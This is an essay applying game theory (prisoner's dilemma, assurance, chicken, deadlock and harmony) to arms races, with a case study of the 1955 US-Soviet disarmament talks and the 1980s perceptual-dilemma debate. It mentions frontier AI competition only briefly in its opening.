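# Which game was it? Misread arms races in nuclear, biological, chemical and anti-satellite weapons, and what they say about AI

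## Five games that fit an arms competition, and how to tell them apart

An arms race is a competition in which each state builds up weapons because its rival is doing so or because it expects its rival to. Since the 1970s, political scientists have commonly described such races with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. In the usual account, both states would be better off if neither armed, but each does better by arming no matter what the other does, so both arm and end up worse off. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma, and writers now often apply it to the competition over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

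Four other games can describe an arms competition, and they call for different remedies. If two governments would both gladly disarm but each fears disarming alone, they need a way to check on each other. Inspections won't help if one of them would rather race than sign. So before asking why an agreement failed, it makes sense to ask what each government would have done if it had been sure of the other's choice.

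### Payoffs, dominant strategies and equilibria

Two states, A and B, each choose once whether to build a weapon (arm) or not (refrain), without seeing the other's choice. A payoff is a number representing how much a state values an outcome. A state's payoff is R when both refrain, T when it alone arms, S when it alone refrains, and P when both arm. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first.

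| | B refrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | R, R | S, T |
| **A arms** | T, S | P, P |

With T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, arming is a dominant strategy for A, meaning it is A's best choice whatever B does. If B refrains, A gets 3 by refraining and 4 by arming. If B arms, A gets 1 by refraining and 2 by arming. B faces the same payoffs, so both arm and get 2 each. Mutual arming is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone, even though each would get 3 if both refrained.

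If we swap two of the numbers, so that R = 4 and T = 3, arming no longer dominates, because a state that is sure of the other's restraint does better by refraining too. Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium, and so is mutual arming. (A third equilibrium, in which the players choose at random, matters little for arms races.) Whether the two states arm or refrain depends on what each expects the other to do.

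### The five games

Jervis (1978) printed these two games side by side in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* and called the one with two equilibria the stag hunt. He used ranks instead of payoffs, with 1 for a state's first choice and 4 for its last.

| | Stag hunt: B cooperates | Stag hunt: B defects | Prisoner's dilemma: B cooperates | Prisoner's dilemma: B defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
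| **A cooperates** | 1, 1 | 4, 2 | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **A defects** | 2, 4 | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

The stag hunt comes from Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, and they all like venison best. A hunter who sees a rabbit can chase it instead, and then those who stayed eat nothing. He leaves his post because he suspects that someone else is about to, not because he wants to gain by cheating, and voicing his suspicion makes the others more likely to leave. The game is also called the trust dilemma or the assurance game, and some AI papers call it a coordination game. "Assurance game" is the clearest label for arms races, and its defining order is R > T and P > S. In the prisoner's dilemma, the order is T > R > P > S, so a state arms both to protect itself and to get ahead.

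Much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less safe, which Jervis called the security dilemma. It gives states a reason for suspicion that hunters lack. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open. Any navy that could do this could also raid a coast or cut off another country's colonies, which the Germans understood and the British often overlooked. Two states that both rank mutual restraint first can therefore frighten each other into arming. Some writers use "security dilemma" to mean a prisoner's dilemma. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) point this out in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* and keep the term for the assurance game.

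In chicken, two drivers race towards each other down the middle of a road. A driver who swerves alone looks like a coward, but if neither swerves, both crash. The payoff order is T > R > S > P. A state that is sure its rival will arm does best to back down, so the game has two equilibria, and in each, one side arms and the other backs down. Jervis observed that the other games become chicken once both sides rank mutual defection last. According to O'Neill's *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (1990), Bertrand Russell compared the arms race to this teenage dare in 1957, and Anatol Rapoport wrote down the matrix in 1965.

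Deadlock has the order T > P > R > S. Arming is dominant, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but the state also prefers an arms race to a treaty. Oye argues in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that the word "cooperation" loses its meaning if even one side prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Harmony is the opposite case, R > T and S > P, in which refraining is best whatever the other side does. Oye's example is a country convinced of free trade, which keeps its borders open to trade even when other countries close theirs. The military counterpart would be a weapon not worth having even if the enemy has it.

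Theorists have written much less about deadlock and harmony, because the players' preferences directly determine the outcome and leave no puzzle. This may have skewed the diagnosis of real conflicts. Harrison Wagner argued in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) that neither the stag hunt nor the prisoner's dilemma is usually a good model of conflict between states. Oye turned this warning into a rule for beginners, who should "think Deadlock" when they observe conflict, before asking why the two sides missed a common interest.

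### Three comparisons

Three questions are enough to tell the games apart, even without a state's complete ranking of the outcomes. Would the state arm if it were sure that the other would refrain (T against R)? Would it arm if it were sure that the other would arm too (S against P)? Does it want an agreement at all (R against P)?

| Game | Payoff order | If sure the other refrains | If sure the other arms | Wants an agreement? | Equilibrium |
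|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | arms | arms | yes | both arm |
| Assurance | R > T and P > S | refrains | arms | yes | both refrain, or both arm |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | arms | refrains | yes | one arms, one refrains |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | arms | arms | no | both arm |
| Harmony | R > T and S > P | refrains | refrains | does not need one | both refrain |

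(The definitions of assurance and harmony do not strictly force R above P, but in the usual versions it is.)

Governments sometimes rank the outcomes in writing. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson about extending a railway from Quetta to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build its own line. If Britain alone built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If Russia alone built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, but Britain would still have spent a good deal of money. Nicholson concluded in favour of building.

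Nicholson clearly put P above S, since he would rather match Russia than fall behind. He also implied that R was above P, because if both sides built railways, they would be in the same position as before but with less money. But he never discussed the case in which neither side built, and Jervis thought this omission strongly biased the analysis. The memorandum therefore doesn't show whether he ranked T above R, and it fits a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game equally well.

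The two sides may also have different preferences. To keep the number of cases manageable, Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, analysed one side's preferences at a time, and noted that the actual games can be built by combining two such patterns. A much-studied combination appears in a model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, which Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out with simple numbers. A benign state has R = 2, T = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. A hostile state has R = 1 and T = 2, with the same P and S. Two benign states are in an assurance game. A hostile state arms whatever the other side does, so a benign state facing one does best to arm too, and mutual arming is the only equilibrium. But a benign state does not know which kind of state it faces.

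A government may also misjudge what its rival wants. If both sides rank mutual restraint first but each believes the other would rather arm alone, they are in a perceptual dilemma. Plous (1985) raised this possibility in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* against the standard account of the US–Soviet race. Jervis explains how a government can sincerely make this mistake. It knows its own arms are defensive and assumes its rival knows this too, so when the rival objects or arms in reply, it takes the reaction as proof of aggressive intent. In 1949, for example, Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that any nation that felt threatened by the NATO treaty should remember the proverb that the guilty flee when no one is chasing them.

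### How much trust an assurance game needs

A state in an assurance game does what it expects the other to do. How sure does it have to be? Let p be the probability, in A's eyes, that B will refrain. From here on the payoffs are amounts, with higher numbers better, and their sizes matter as well as their order. Refraining gives A an expected payoff of pR + (1 − p)S, and arming gives pT + (1 − p)P. Refraining is at least as good when

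p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S),

which rearranges to

p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

R − T is what A loses by arming against a state that would have refrained. P − S is what A loses by refraining against a state that arms. With R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, both differences are 1, so A will refrain only if it thinks the probability that B will refrain is at least 1/2. If refraining alone would be a disaster, with S = −10 and the other payoffs unchanged, P − S becomes 12 and the threshold rises to 12/13, or about 92%. A still prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome, but it will arm if it sees a one-in-ten chance that B will, and it will look much like an aggressor to outsiders.

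Disputes inside a government are often disputes about S. Jervis cites the American debate over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Its opponents thought the United States had enough of a safety margin to survive a Soviet lead, while its advocates thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. Anyone who accepts the advocates' value of S needs far more trust before restraint makes sense, even if both camps would have preferred a world without the weapon. Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* includes similar differences in its model. The "normal" type arms only if it is almost sure that the opponent will, and the "fairly tough" type does whatever it thinks the opponent is most likely to do. Both are assurance players, with thresholds near zero and one half respectively.

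Acemoglu and Wolitzky derive the same cutoff as the highest tolerable probability that the opponent is a bad type who always arms. They show that the trust has to be mutual. Suppose everybody knows that A is peaceful, but A's doubts about B exceed the cutoff. A then arms, and B, who would have refrained, foresees this and arms as well, so A's good reputation does not help. Enough trust on both sides makes peace possible, but mutual arming remains an equilibrium because a state that expects its opponent to arm will arm too.

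The threshold changes if one state can move first and the other can see the move. Suppose A moves first and B matches whatever it sees, unless B is a bad type. If A arms, B will arm in reply and A will get P, so A can no longer hope for T. A should therefore refrain when pR + (1 − p)S ≥ P, or p ≥ (P − S)/(R − S), where p is now the chance that B is not a bad type. With the original numbers, the threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/3. This advantage depends on B reading the move correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky give a general condition for when moving first helps. In this example, the advantage disappears once B would mistake A's restraint for arming a third of the time.

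### Why mutual arming does not identify the game

When two states arm year after year, an observer can conclude little from that about what they want. According to a note in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, the only formal requirement for an arms race is that each side prefer mutual escalation to cutting back alone (P > S). The prisoner's dilemma, deadlock and an assurance game in which trust has failed all meet this requirement, while chicken and harmony do not. Downs and colleagues left chicken out of their list of arms race models because it is too unstable to describe years of continual defection. They accepted, though, that some of the games they excluded can lead to races when the sides have poor information.

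R is hard to estimate because it is the value of an outcome that did not happen, yet two of the three comparisons depend on it. Evidence about R has to come from something other than the weapons themselves.

Internal documents come closest to a direct answer when officials wrote down what they would do if the other side stopped. These documents need careful reading, because an official can argue for a policy without ever ranking the outcome that matters most, as Nicholson did in the memorandum, and an official who wants a budget has a motive for saying the enemy will arm regardless.

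A unilateral cut is more like an experiment. A rival in an assurance game should follow it once convinced that the cut is real, whereas a rival in deadlock or in a one-off prisoner's dilemma will carry on arming. If the rival never believed in the cut, its failure to follow is only weak evidence of deadlock or a prisoner's dilemma. A rival that does follow can also mislead, because in Kydd's model, as Yoder and Haynes explain, a hostile state will copy a peaceful one while the stakes are small to exploit it when they are large. The other side can learn from restraint only if a hostile state would have lost too much by faking it.

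Offers of verification (checking by inspection, sensors or intelligence that a party keeps an agreement) mainly help show how a state ranks R against P. A state that wants mutual restraint but fears cheating should welcome a workable scheme and negotiate the details, whereas a state in deadlock will find a new objection each time an old one is met. A single refusal or offer proves little, since inspectors may see things that a government has good reasons to hide, and governments also propose what they expect the other side to reject, as some suspect happened in the disarmament talks of 1955. We learn the most when the other side accepts an offer.

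### How the prisoner's dilemma became the standard model

Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood introduced the game in January 1950 in an experiment at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, gives the details. The same two people played the game 100 times. The first player got half a cent if both cooperated, a cent if he alone defected, nothing if both defected, and lost a cent if he alone cooperated. The second player's payoffs were different amounts but ranked in the same order. If both had always defected, which was the only equilibrium, the first player would have earned nothing and the second 50 cents. If both had always cooperated, the first would have earned 50 cents and the second a dollar. They finished with 40 cents and 65 cents.

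Dresher and Flood took this as evidence against the idea that people play equilibrium strategies. John Nash disagreed, and his reply to this first experiment already contained the main idea about repeated play. He wrote to them that the players were playing one large game of many moves, in which a strategy includes reactions to what the other player has done. Each could cooperate until the other defected and then defect from then on. This is an equilibrium if the game has no fixed end, though it falls just short of one if the players know which round is the last.

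The prisoner's dilemma took about two decades to become the usual picture of an arms race. O'Neill looked for examples of game theory shaping nuclear strategy in the 1940s and 1950s and found almost none, despite its reputation for having done so. Hardly any serious game-theoretic model of nuclear strategy came out before the second half of the 1960s, when the main doctrines were already in place. For the prisoner's dilemma as a common arms race model, Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, cites Glenn Snyder's 1971 article on the prisoner's dilemma and chicken in international politics and Robert Axelrod's 1984 book *The Evolution of Cooperation*. It helped that scholars were arguing about whether states can cooperate without a world government, because the repeated game was an accessible way to put the question.

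The arithmetic of repetition is short. Two states play a prisoner's dilemma every year, and each refrains until the other arms, then arms for good. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a state gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. Refraining for ever is worth R/(1 − δ). Arming now brings T once and P from then on, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Refraining pays when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P),

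which is 1/2 for T = 4, R = 3 and P = 2. If the other side needs k years to notice, the cheat collects T for k years, and δ^k takes the place of δ in the condition. With a five-year delay δ has to be at least 0.87. Verification matters here because it shortens k.

Repetition makes the prisoner's dilemma behave like an assurance game: refraining is worthwhile if the other side will reciprocate, but arming for ever is also an equilibrium. Axelrod's favoured strategy was tit for tat, which is to cooperate at first and then copy the other player's last move. Oye notes that a government using this strategy must be able to tell cooperation from defection and change its own policy in response, which arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist even when cancelling a weapon would reciprocate a rival's cancellation. He also warns that repetition can make chicken worse, because a driver who expects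 to meet the same opponent again has a reason to build a reputation for never swerving. Credible reciprocity can offset this, because the driver must then also weigh the harm from future collisions.

All this assumes that each round leaves the next one unchanged. Oye thought that annual military budgets fit this assumption fairly well and that a surprise attack does not. Fearon doubts that any standard repeated game is a good model, because weapons accumulate and states can use them. In the simplest version of his own model, an attacker wins if it has at least m times as many arms as the defender. If two equal states are patient and value conquest enough, they build until neither could win by adding one more unit before the other responds, so the race can stop without a treaty or tacit deal. Each state stops at the smallest whole number of units above 1/(m − 1), which is one if m is 3 and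 eleven if m is 1.1. This number grows without limit as m approaches 1.

### What each game implies for policy

Downs and colleagues examined whether unilateral action, tacit bargaining (signalling through deeds instead of diplomacy) or negotiation can slow an arms race under different patterns of the rivals' preferences. A method that works under one pattern can fail or backfire under another.

In a prisoner's dilemma the problem is the temptation to cheat (T), and the remedy is enforcement, through quick detection and a penalty that a cheat cannot escape. Oye notes that even publicising an agreement helps a little, because it lowers the payoff from breaking it. If T falls below the reward for mutual cooperation (R), the states are in an assurance game. But the effects of changing payoffs can be hard to predict. Downs and colleagues consider a defence that makes each of the rival's weapons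 10% less effective. The rival now needs more weapons to achieve the same result, but that result also costs more, so it may build more weapons, fewer, or the same number, depending on how strongly it reacts to price.

An assurance game calls for reassurance, which can work by raising p or lowering the threshold. Jervis recommends inspection and splitting one large exchange into many small ones, so that a betrayal at any one step does little harm. Making the other side less vulnerable also helps. Around 1960 some American analysts argued that both countries would gain if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better. Kydd's theory implies that two benign states can always find a gesture of the right size to show each other that they are benign, however deep their distrust. Yoder and Haynes tested this in a laboratory. Gestures worked best at intermediate stakes, as the theory predicts, but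 cooperation was much rarer than it predicts, and low initial trust did lasting damage. Governments may do better or worse than experimental subjects, but the result is still a reason not to rely on gestures alone.

In chicken, reassurance is risky because a state that shows how much it fears a collision signals to its rival that arming is safe. Each side gains from commitment, meaning any step that convinces the other it will not back down, and disaster typically comes when both sides commit. In deadlock, neither inspections nor commitments help, because the state does not want what the agreement offers. The remaining option is to change its preferences by making the race more expensive, waiting for a different government, or using persuasion. In the first strategic arms talks, American negotiators tried to persuade their Soviet counterparts by teaching them the logic of mutual assured destruction.

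A wrong diagnosis does harm in both directions. Treating a frightened state as a greedy one produces the spiral that Jervis described. He also described the opposite mistake, which Britain made in the 1930s. British leaders tended to believe that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their views about how the First World War had started, and they followed a policy that would have suited a Germany that wanted to keep the status quo.

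## The US–Soviet nuclear competition: deadlock in 1955, misperception in the 1980s

The US–Soviet nuclear competition is the standard example of a prisoner's dilemma between states. But it lasted more than forty years, and each government's ranking of the outcomes may have changed in that time. The evidence is best for two periods. For the disarmament talks of 1955, declassified papers show what American officials told one another in secret. For the 1980s, the evidence comes from surveys and public statements, which are easier to collect than secret papers but less trustworthy.

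### The offer of 10 May 1955

In 1954 the United Nations handed its disarmament talks to a subcommittee of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Canada and the Soviet Union. The Western delegates supported a British-French plan under which armies would shrink in stages to fixed ceilings and a ban on nuclear weapons would take effect late in the process. Soviet delegates had wanted the nuclear ban at the start, along with equal percentage cuts that would have preserved their lead in troops.

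On 10 May 1955, in London, the Soviet delegation accepted much of the Western plan. It accepted the proposed ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million troops each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. It agreed that the nuclear ban should wait until countries had made three quarters of their conventional cuts. It offered permanent control posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields, and conceded that no inspectors could be sure of finding every hidden bomb. The Soviet proposal also included terms less welcome in the West, such as an early halt to nuclear tests and the closing of foreign bases. Evangelista (1990) nevertheless judges in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* that the two sides were close to agreement on the main terms of a treaty.

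The American delegate, James Wadsworth, at first welcomed the offer as a large step towards Western ideas, but the subcommittee adjourned on 18 May without bargaining over it. At the Geneva summit on 21 July, President Eisenhower made a different proposal, later known as Open Skies, under which the two countries would exchange blueprints of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's special assistant for disarmament, represented the United States when the subcommittee met again. On 6 September he placed a reservation on all the substantive positions that the United States had taken before Geneva, including those that the Soviet offer had moved towards.

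Evangelista concluded from the declassified papers that the United States did not favour an agreement at the time, so the game was deadlock. Fear of Soviet cheating would also explain the retreat, but would fit either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

### How American officials ranked the outcomes

In deadlock, a government prefers mutual arming to mutual restraint (P > R). To test Evangelista's claim, we need to know whether American officials would have accepted a treaty they expected Moscow to keep.

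Eisenhower came closest to wanting an agreement to abolish nuclear weapons. In February 1955 he told the National Security Council that he would accept abolition at once, even without cuts in conventional forces, if someone showed him a foolproof system for verifying it. But he had become convinced that nobody could devise one, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 236th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). Eisenhower therefore preferred mutual disarmament (R) to mutual armament (P), and the obstacle was verification.

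The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, wanted the United States to stop negotiating on disarmament, atomic energy and every other world issue until Moscow showed a basic change of attitude. In *Negotiations with the Soviet Bloc* (1954), a top-secret memorandum to Defense Secretary Charles Wilson, they called it unrealistic to expect any disarmament agreement that would not seriously harm American security. They listed eight actions that would count as evidence of this change, and said that even some of them might be enough. The list included freeing German and Japanese prisoners, releasing the satellite states, removing the Iron Curtain and showing a willingness to conclude peace treaties with Germany and Austria.

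Austria also came up when State and Defense officials met in January 1955. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, January 4, 1955* (1955) records an argument that an Austrian treaty would be an easier test of Soviet intentions than disarmament, and that if Moscow made agreements of that kind, a disarmament agreement would follow almost as a matter of course. The Soviet Union signed the Austrian State Treaty on 15 May, five days after its disarmament offer. Eight months later Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, still told the Council that the Soviets had "no intention whatever of keeping any agreement" that they could profitably escape. It is at least suggestive that meeting one of the chiefs' conditions changed so little, although the treaty was a small part of their list and they had asked for a change of attitude across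 the board.

On 26 May, sixteen days after the Soviet offer, Stassen recommended that the United States stop proposing the elimination of nuclear weapons. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), he instead wanted an agreement that would level off the means of delivery and set up inspections to warn of a surprise attack. During a first phase of five or perhaps ten years, the United States would keep its large nuclear force. Eisenhower largely agreed that a ban offered little hope. The public retreat in September therefore came out of a review that was already under way when Moscow made its offer.

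Evangelista also cites papers from the following five weeks: a memorandum from Radford to Wilson on 16 June, one from Wilson to Eisenhower on 28 June, and the minutes of the Council meeting on 30 June. Reagan administration officials refused in 1982 to declassify much of Wilson's memorandum, and Evangelista obtained the full text only in July 1989. According to the source notes in the State Department's *Review of Basic Disarmament Policy*, an aide told Eisenhower of the memorandum's contents the day before the Council met.

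The arguments continued in January 1956, when Stassen asked the Council to approve his plan. He wanted 30,000 to 40,000 inspectors in the Soviet bloc. In return, the United States would cut its forces from 2.8 million to about 2.5 million over the first year of inspection, and later reserve new nuclear production for peaceful purposes. It would not destroy existing weapons, stop testing or make drastic cuts for about five years. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 274th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956) shows how far apart the president's advisers were.

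Secretary of State John Foster Dulles predicted that Moscow would never accept such a system. He suggested controlling bombers, missiles and submarines instead, which perhaps a thousand inspectors could do. Wilson also thought fewer inspectors might be enough if they could move freely, and he cared more about what the United States would do after a violation. The chiefs opposed any reduction until the inspection system had proved itself. Treasury Secretary George Humphrey said that nuclear capability was America's one great advantage and that he would not limit it while Soviet conventional forces remained unlimited. Eisenhower said he could have written the chiefs' objections himself, but he thought they were looking too far ahead. He told the Council that the United States was piling up arms because it did not know what else to do.

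Dulles then said disarmament proposals were probably "an operation in public relations". He doubted that real disarmament was possible before the Russians showed good faith, but thought the United States had to appear to seek it or lose its allies. Stassen replied that the best propaganda would be a proposal the government was prepared to carry out.

These papers support Evangelista's main point that no winning coalition in Washington wanted the proposed agreement. They give less clear evidence of deadlock in the strict sense. The chiefs mostly argued that Moscow would cheat, so they were comparing mutual arming (P) with being cheated (S), and an assurance player with no trust would make the same argument. Humphrey's argument is closer to deadlock because he valued the nuclear lead for its own sake, at least while the Soviet army stayed large.

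The ranking also depends on which treaty R stands for. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to give up its nuclear lead. Open Skies would have let it keep that lead while the Soviet Union gave up much of its secrecy. Each government's proposal favored its own side. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) treats Open Skies as a failed attempt at cooperation, but Khrushchev told Eisenhower at the buffet after the session that the plan was impractical and mainly propaganda, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). Dulles's remark six months later suggests that Khrushchev was partly right about the administration, if not about Eisenhower himself.

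### Bargaining abroad and at home

A payoff table that treats the United States as a single player leaves out the quarrel between Stassen and the Joint Chiefs. Evangelista used the case to criticise tit for tat, the strategy of copying the other government's last move, because it treats each government as a single person and ignores domestic pressure to arm. He made a related criticism of graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction (GRIT), a plan by the psychologist Charles Osgood. In GRIT, one side announces a series of small concessions and invites the other to respond, to reduce distrust gradually. This can work if distrust is the obstacle, but it has much less to offer if powerful people in the other capital don't want the treaty.

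The political scientist Robert Putnam described the general problem in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), which Evangelista cites. In Putnam's two-level game, leaders bargain with a foreign government and with groups at home at the same time. A country's win-set, in Putnam's term, is the set of agreements that the groups at home would ratify. A deal is possible only if the two win-sets overlap, however well the leaders get on. A small win-set can help a negotiator, who can say truthfully that his parliament will accept nothing less, but if it is too small, no deal is possible.

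Suppose, for example, that Moscow could have accepted up to 5,000 inspectors. Dulles's figure of 1,000 would have fallen within its win-set and Stassen's 30,000 outside it. Whether a deal was possible would then have depended on which official prevailed in Washington, and Eisenhower's wish for an agreement would not have been enough. The chiefs also worried about allies. Radford warned that once the United States made the proposals, allied pressure would keep it from withdrawing, even if they turned out badly. He therefore had a reason to block an offer he disliked before it was made, however unlikely Moscow was to accept it.

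The chiefs also had a strategy to protect. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1955-1956* (Condit, 1992) describes how the administration, under its New Look policy, was shrinking its conventional forces and relying on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation. A nuclear ban would have removed the weapons that the administration was counting on to replace soldiers. Radford backed the policy enthusiastically. General Matthew Ridgway, the army chief, thought massive retaliation inadequate and opposed the resulting cuts in the army. He retired on 30 June 1955.

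Soviet supporters of arms control had domestic opponents too, and this distorted what the West heard from them. Evangelista notes that they often had to argue at home that Soviet strength made negotiation safe, because admitting weakness would have helped their critics. Some Western analysts believed these claims and concluded that Soviet leaders felt confident, even though the nuclear balance then heavily favoured the United States.

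The Soviet Union announced a cut of 640,000 troops in August 1955 and a further 1.2 million in May 1956. These cuts are weak evidence about which game it was playing, although a unilateral cut is normally good evidence. Both the Soviet Union and the United States were replacing soldiers with nuclear weapons and had reasons to shrink their armies whatever the other did.

### The perceptual dilemma

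By the 1980s, the problem may have been the opposite, with each side wanting restraint but not believing that the other did. This is the perceptual dilemma that Plous proposed in 1985. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Both refrain | It alone arms | Both arm | It alone refrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A side's real payoffs** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Payoffs its rival thinks it has** | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

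In reality each side would refrain from arming if it were sure the other would too. But each thinks that arming is the other's dominant strategy, so it expects the other to arm, in which case it gets 2 by arming and 1 by refraining. Both therefore arm, and to an outside observer their behavior looks exactly like a prisoner's dilemma.

Plous surveyed US senators to find out what the two sides wanted. He could not reach the Soviet leadership, so he used other people as stand-ins for the Soviet political elite. He also reviewed American and Soviet political declarations. He concluded that the two sides saw the payoffs differently and that neither saw them correctly. The Soviet evidence is weaker than the American because it rests on stand-ins and public declarations.

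If Plous was right, a generous opening move should achieve more than the prisoner's dilemma predicts. He tested this in a 1987 experiment in which some subjects played a prisoner's dilemma and others a perceptual dilemma. In each game, the opposing side followed one of two strategies. Under Status Quo, it matched what the subject did. Under Disarmament Initiatives, it cooperated unconditionally for a period before matching. Status Quo sustained competition and hostile attitudes and emotions in both games. Disarmament Initiatives produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma.

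The reason is that a subject in a prisoner's dilemma can profit by exploiting an opponent that cooperates unconditionally, while in a perceptual dilemma he discovers that he was wrong about the opponent and has no wish to exploit it. The experiment is useful for choosing a policy once the game is known, and it shows how matching can prolong a race that neither side wants. But Plous assigned the games to his subjects, so we can't learn from the results which one the superpowers were playing.

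Plous published his survey in 1985, so it cannot show what the two governments wanted thirty years earlier. The perceptual dilemma is therefore best read as a diagnosis of the 1980s, which does not contradict Evangelista's account of 1955.

Researchers in Australia asked federal parliamentarians, members of the Chamber of Commerce, soldiers and peace groups about the superpowers' preferences. The respondents saw a prisoner's dilemma more often than a perceptual dilemma, and they often described both countries as aggressive. Their answers are weak evidence of what the American and Soviet governments wanted, because Australians were judging from a distance. But they do show that people outside the two governments often attributed to them the preferences that, on Plous's account, each wrongly attributed to the other.

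### Whether stated preferences are cheap talk

The main weakness of Plous's evidence is that a politician can say he prefers mutual disarmament without losing anything or committing himself to it. Economists call such statements cheap talk. A government that hoped to arm alone would say the same thing, since it too would like its rival to disarm.

In 1956, American public declarations suggested a government committed to disarmament, but in secret its secretary of state was describing disarmament proposals as public relations. Treaties can also mislead. The preamble to START I, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range nuclear weapons, says that both countries have an interest in strengthening strategic stability. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) disputes that strategic stability was ever the shared conceptual basis for their cooperation.

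A senator's answer to a survey is somewhat better evidence than a speech to the United Nations, because he has less reason to shape it for a Soviet audience. But senators vote on budgets and ratify treaties; they do not decide which weapons to build. The survey is therefore better evidence of the American win-set, Putnam's term for the agreements that could win ratification at home, than of the president's preferences.

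The two governments' behavior in the 1980s is mixed evidence about which game they were playing. The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons from August 1985 until February 1987, while the United States kept testing. Moscow had visibly given up about 18 months of tests, and an American government that wanted a mutual halt should have stopped too once it was convinced that the restraint was real. Perhaps it was never convinced, since officials suspected that Moscow had stopped at a convenient moment. The simpler explanation is that the administration wanted to keep testing whatever Moscow did.

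In the INF Treaty of December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and Moscow accepted American inspectors at its missile sites. The inspections are better evidence that Moscow wanted restraint than any survey answer, because it gave up secrecy it had guarded for decades. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, without a treaty. But by then the Soviet Union was falling apart, and its government had less to gain from racing than in 1985.

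Domestic resistance also persisted in the United States. Evangelista notes that the US Navy opposed intrusive inspections that would have distinguished nuclear cruise missiles from conventional ones. So even in the late 1980s, a country could want restraint in one type of weapon and refuse it in another.

### How a small fear can spread

The perceptual dilemma arises only when both governments are badly wrong about each other. Baliga and Sjöström showed in 2004 that peaceful governments can end up in a race even when their doubts are much smaller and neither makes an error of reasoning.

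In their model, both sides get 0 if neither builds a new weapon. A side that stays unarmed while its rival builds loses d. Building costs c, which is always less than d and includes political and moral costs as well as money. A side that builds while its rival does not also gains μ. A government with c below μ always builds. Any other government prefers that neither side build, but will build if it thinks its rival probably will. Each government knows its own c but only the range of possible values for its rival's.

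Let p be the chance that the rival builds. Building is then worthwhile if c is no more than (1 − p)μ + pd. Suppose that d is 10, that μ is 0.4, and that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8. Then 5% of governments build whatever the rival does. A 5% risk of facing an armed rival makes building worthwhile at any cost up to 0.88, so 11% of governments build. An 11% risk raises the limit to 1.46 and the share to 18%. The share then rises to 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%. In the only equilibrium, every government builds, although 95% of them would have preferred that nobody build.

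Fear spreads this way only if there are some governments at every level of reluctance. If the same 5% always built and all the others had costs between 5 and 8, the first step would raise the limit to 0.88 and no other government would build. Under what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition, fear spreads to everyone if F(c)d ≥ c at every possible cost c, where F(c) is the share of governments whose cost is c or less. Both sides must also be uncertain about each other's costs. If everyone knew that one government's cost was comfortably high, the fear would stop spreading.

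Talking can help prevent an arms race, even though every government wants its rival to disarm and so has a reason to sound friendly. In Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium, each government first sends a dovish or hawkish message. The great majority, for whom building weapons has a high cost, are sincere doves. The few that will always build also send the dovish message, because it gives them the best chance of facing an unarmed rival. Those in between, who care most about matching the other side, send the hawkish message. If both messages are hawkish, neither side builds, because each has learned that the other is tough but not set on arming. If the messages differ, both build. If both are dovish, the sincere doves refrain and accept a small risk that the rival will build anyway. When governments that always build are rare enough, talking reduces the chance of a race from certainty to almost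 zero.

Baliga and Sjöström cite Ronald Reagan as an example of the hawkish strategy. He called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983 and later concluded successful arms control talks, once he was convinced that Moscow would not take advantage of the United States. On this reading, he could use harsh language and still want mutual restraint. The model also strengthens the objection to surveys, because both the most peaceful and the most aggressive governments would make dovish statements.

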